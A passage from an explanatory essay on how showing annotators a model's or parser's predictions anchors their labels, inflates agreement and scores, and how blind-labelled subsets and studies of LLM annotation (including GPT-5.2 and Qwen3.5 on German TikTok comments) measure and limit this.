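Testing a different model from the one that suggested the labels would remove only part of the inflation. Berzak, Huang and colleagues showed this with parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence, in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). Five trained students worked on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another reviewed it, while two others each corrected a different parser's output. The table shows the share of words that each parser connected and labelled correctly when scored against each set of the students' analyses.

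| Source of the answers | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers were equally good by the students' own analysis, but each scored higher than the other on answers that started from its own output. Each also gained two or three points on answers that started from the other's output, because their outputs partly overlapped. Language models' labels may overlap too. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Llama matched each other more closely (an F1 score of 0.62) than either matched the unassisted majority.

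### When agreement stops being evidence

Researchers usually report how often annotators agree as evidence that the labels are reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence when the annotators have seen the same prediction, because the prediction, rather than something in the comment, may have led them to the same answer. The reviewers in *Legal Guidance in the Wild* agreed 96.5% of the time about whether a conversation contained legal guidance, but both had started from the model's answer. *JABER* (2026) proposes a quality check that estimates the chance that a label is correct together with the chance that the people and models judging it share a bias.

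Agreement can rise while labels get worse. Two random readers of the comment that 40% find toxic agree 52% of the time. If half of the readers who would have called it harmless switch to a wrong "toxic" prediction, 70% call it toxic and two random readers agree 58% of the time. The majority label from five readers is then wrong 84% of the time. A smaller shift can be hard to detect from agreement. If 18% switch, agreement falls only slightly, from 52% to 50%, even though the majority label becomes much less accurate.

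Removing the items people disagree about will raise agreement however they reached their answers. This is a further problem with the check in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, which found similar agreement among annotators with and without a model's hints. The paper reports that filtering raised agreement to 0.94 in both cases, and treats this as more evidence that the labels are reliable. In the main dataset, filtering removed 2,593 of 8,438 items for lack of consensus. Another step removed 276 items on which people's consensus differed from the item's intended meaning.

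When groups of readers differ about toxicity, showing everyone the same prediction also hides some of the difference. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another would call a comment toxic. If 18% of the people who disagree with the prediction switch, the gap between the groups shrinks from 60 points to 49, whether the prediction is "toxic" or "not toxic". If 45% switch, it shrinks to 33 points. Both figures assume that the two groups defer to the model equally, which nobody has established for toxicity.

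Showing raters a classifier's prediction does the most damage to datasets that keep every person's rating so that researchers can study disagreement, because the ratings still look like separate opinions. A dataset that stores only the majority's answer would have lost the differences between raters anyway.

### When the shift makes labels better

A prediction can also correct people's labels. If the classifier rightly predicts "not toxic" for the comment that 40% of readers find toxic, the same switch rate lowers the chance of a wrong majority from 32% to 20%, while a wrong prediction raises it to 51.5%. On comments that split readers this way, showing predictions would improve the majority labels if the classifier were right more than about 63% of the time. The classifier can be slightly less accurate than the unassisted majority, which is right 68% of the time, and still help because its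 prediction adds information to the readers' own judgments.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues make a strong case for trusting models. They trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Some learned from 3,800 comments labelled by crowdworkers, and others from nearly 25,000 labelled by GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better on a test set labelled by people. GPT-5.2's labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the crowdworkers'.

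The comparison favours GPT-5.2 in two ways. The classifiers trained on its labels had more than six times as many examples to learn from, and each crowdworker label used for training came from one person, so there was no majority vote to correct mistakes. But dataset builders face the same difference in price, so the comparison is a fair guide to what a fixed budget can buy. Nobody reviewed GPT-5.2's labels before training, so the experiment does not test what happens when people and a model label together.

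The result also depended on the model and the prompt. GPT-5.2 did well when it answered two questions: first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. It labelled 21.8% of comments hostile this way, but 30.2% when it answered a single question. Qwen3.5, an open model, labelled 30.6% hostile with the two questions, and classifiers trained on its labels learned its bias, flagging too many comments about border control and economic competition. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) found widespread bias among 17 models labelling hate speech in Bangla, and small differences in wording changed their labels.

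Even within one task, experiments disagree about whether correcting a machine's labels gives better results than starting from scratch. In 1993, Marcus and colleagues found that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels was faster than labeling from scratch and gave better, more consistent labels. Berzak and colleagues later had judges compare students' own analyses with parser output that students had corrected, without knowing which was which. Where the two differed, judges preferred the students' own analysis 57% to 64% of the time. Some of that advantage may have come from extra work, because two students had worked on each of those analyses and only one had corrected each parser's output.

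### Keeping some labels blind

Dataset builders can measure the shift by having people label a sample of comments without seeing any prediction. Hakimi and colleagues could judge GPT-5.2's labels fairly because their crowdworkers had labelled the test comments independently. They also had an expert relabel 120 of these comments without seeing the crowdworkers' answers, and the expert agreed with the crowdworkers' majority label on 88% of them.

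A dataset builder would set up such a subset by drawing comments at random before the reviewing starts. She would recruit people from the same pool as her reviewers who have not worked with the model's suggestions, and ask them the same question about each comment without showing them the predictions. A second group would label the same comments with the predictions visible. If the second group agrees with the model more often, the difference is the effect of the predictions. She would score the model only against the blind labels.

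*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that nobody should use these comments as examples in a prompt or as training data, because that would also inflate the model's score. It also mentions having a strong model propose the reference labels for people to verify, but Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that this would bring back much of the problem.

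A small blind-labeled subset gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If the model matches 80% of the blind labels, the margin of error is about 8 points with 100 comments and about 2.5 with 1,000. Toxic comments are also rare on ordinary sites, so a random sample of 1,000 might include only ten. The dataset builder would need to add extra high-scoring comments and give them less weight when estimating overall accuracy. At the eight cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid, five labels for each of 1,000 comments would cost about $415.

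Even 100 human labels can be useful for testing a hypothesis. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and checked whether the labels led to the right statistical conclusions. Using 100 human labels alone produced false findings about 10% of the time. Mixing human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors did so 30% to 40% of the time. But small samples miss many real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of the conclusions were wrong.

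Measuring how much a classifier's prediction shifts people's labels doesn't show which labels are better. A dataset builder who wants to know what most readers think can ask more readers. One who wants to know whether a comment breaks a rule needs someone who knows the rule to judge the disputed comments, without being told which labels came from people who saw the prediction. One who wants people's own reactions already has them in the labels from people who didn't see it.

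Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, tried a cheaper method in which the first expert never sees the model's label. They labelled whether claims in posts from a white supremacist forum were worth fact-checking, not whether the posts were hateful. One expert and a language model separately labelled all 1,615 claims. A second expert then settled the 754 claims on which they disagreed, seeing both labels in random order without knowing which was the model's. The second expert chose the first expert's label 78% of the time and the model's 18%.

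The final labels agreed closely with labels from an all-human process (0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some of that agreement arose because the all-human process reused the first expert's labels. The judge also never saw claims on which the expert and the model made the same mistake.

Berzak and colleagues suggest saving time differently, by having people review only the labels on which several programs agree and label everything else from scratch. In their experiment, judges preferred the students' analysis 74% to 85% of the time when a reviewer had approved something only one parser proposed, but 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had proposed it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some support from newer models. Experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled alike, and 60% of the time on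 texts they labelled differently. Blind labels would be most informative where the models disagree, though a dataset builder would still need some where they agree, to catch mistakes that all the models make.

Hiding the prediction from labelers prevents the errors that seeing it would cause, but not the errors they already share with the model. A classifier trained on labels from crowdworkers who mistook friendly swearing for abuse will agree with new crowdworkers who make the same mistake. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that every test that uses human labels as its reference has this limitation. In its simulations, a better model could also fail the test when only the people were biased, because it agreed with them less often.
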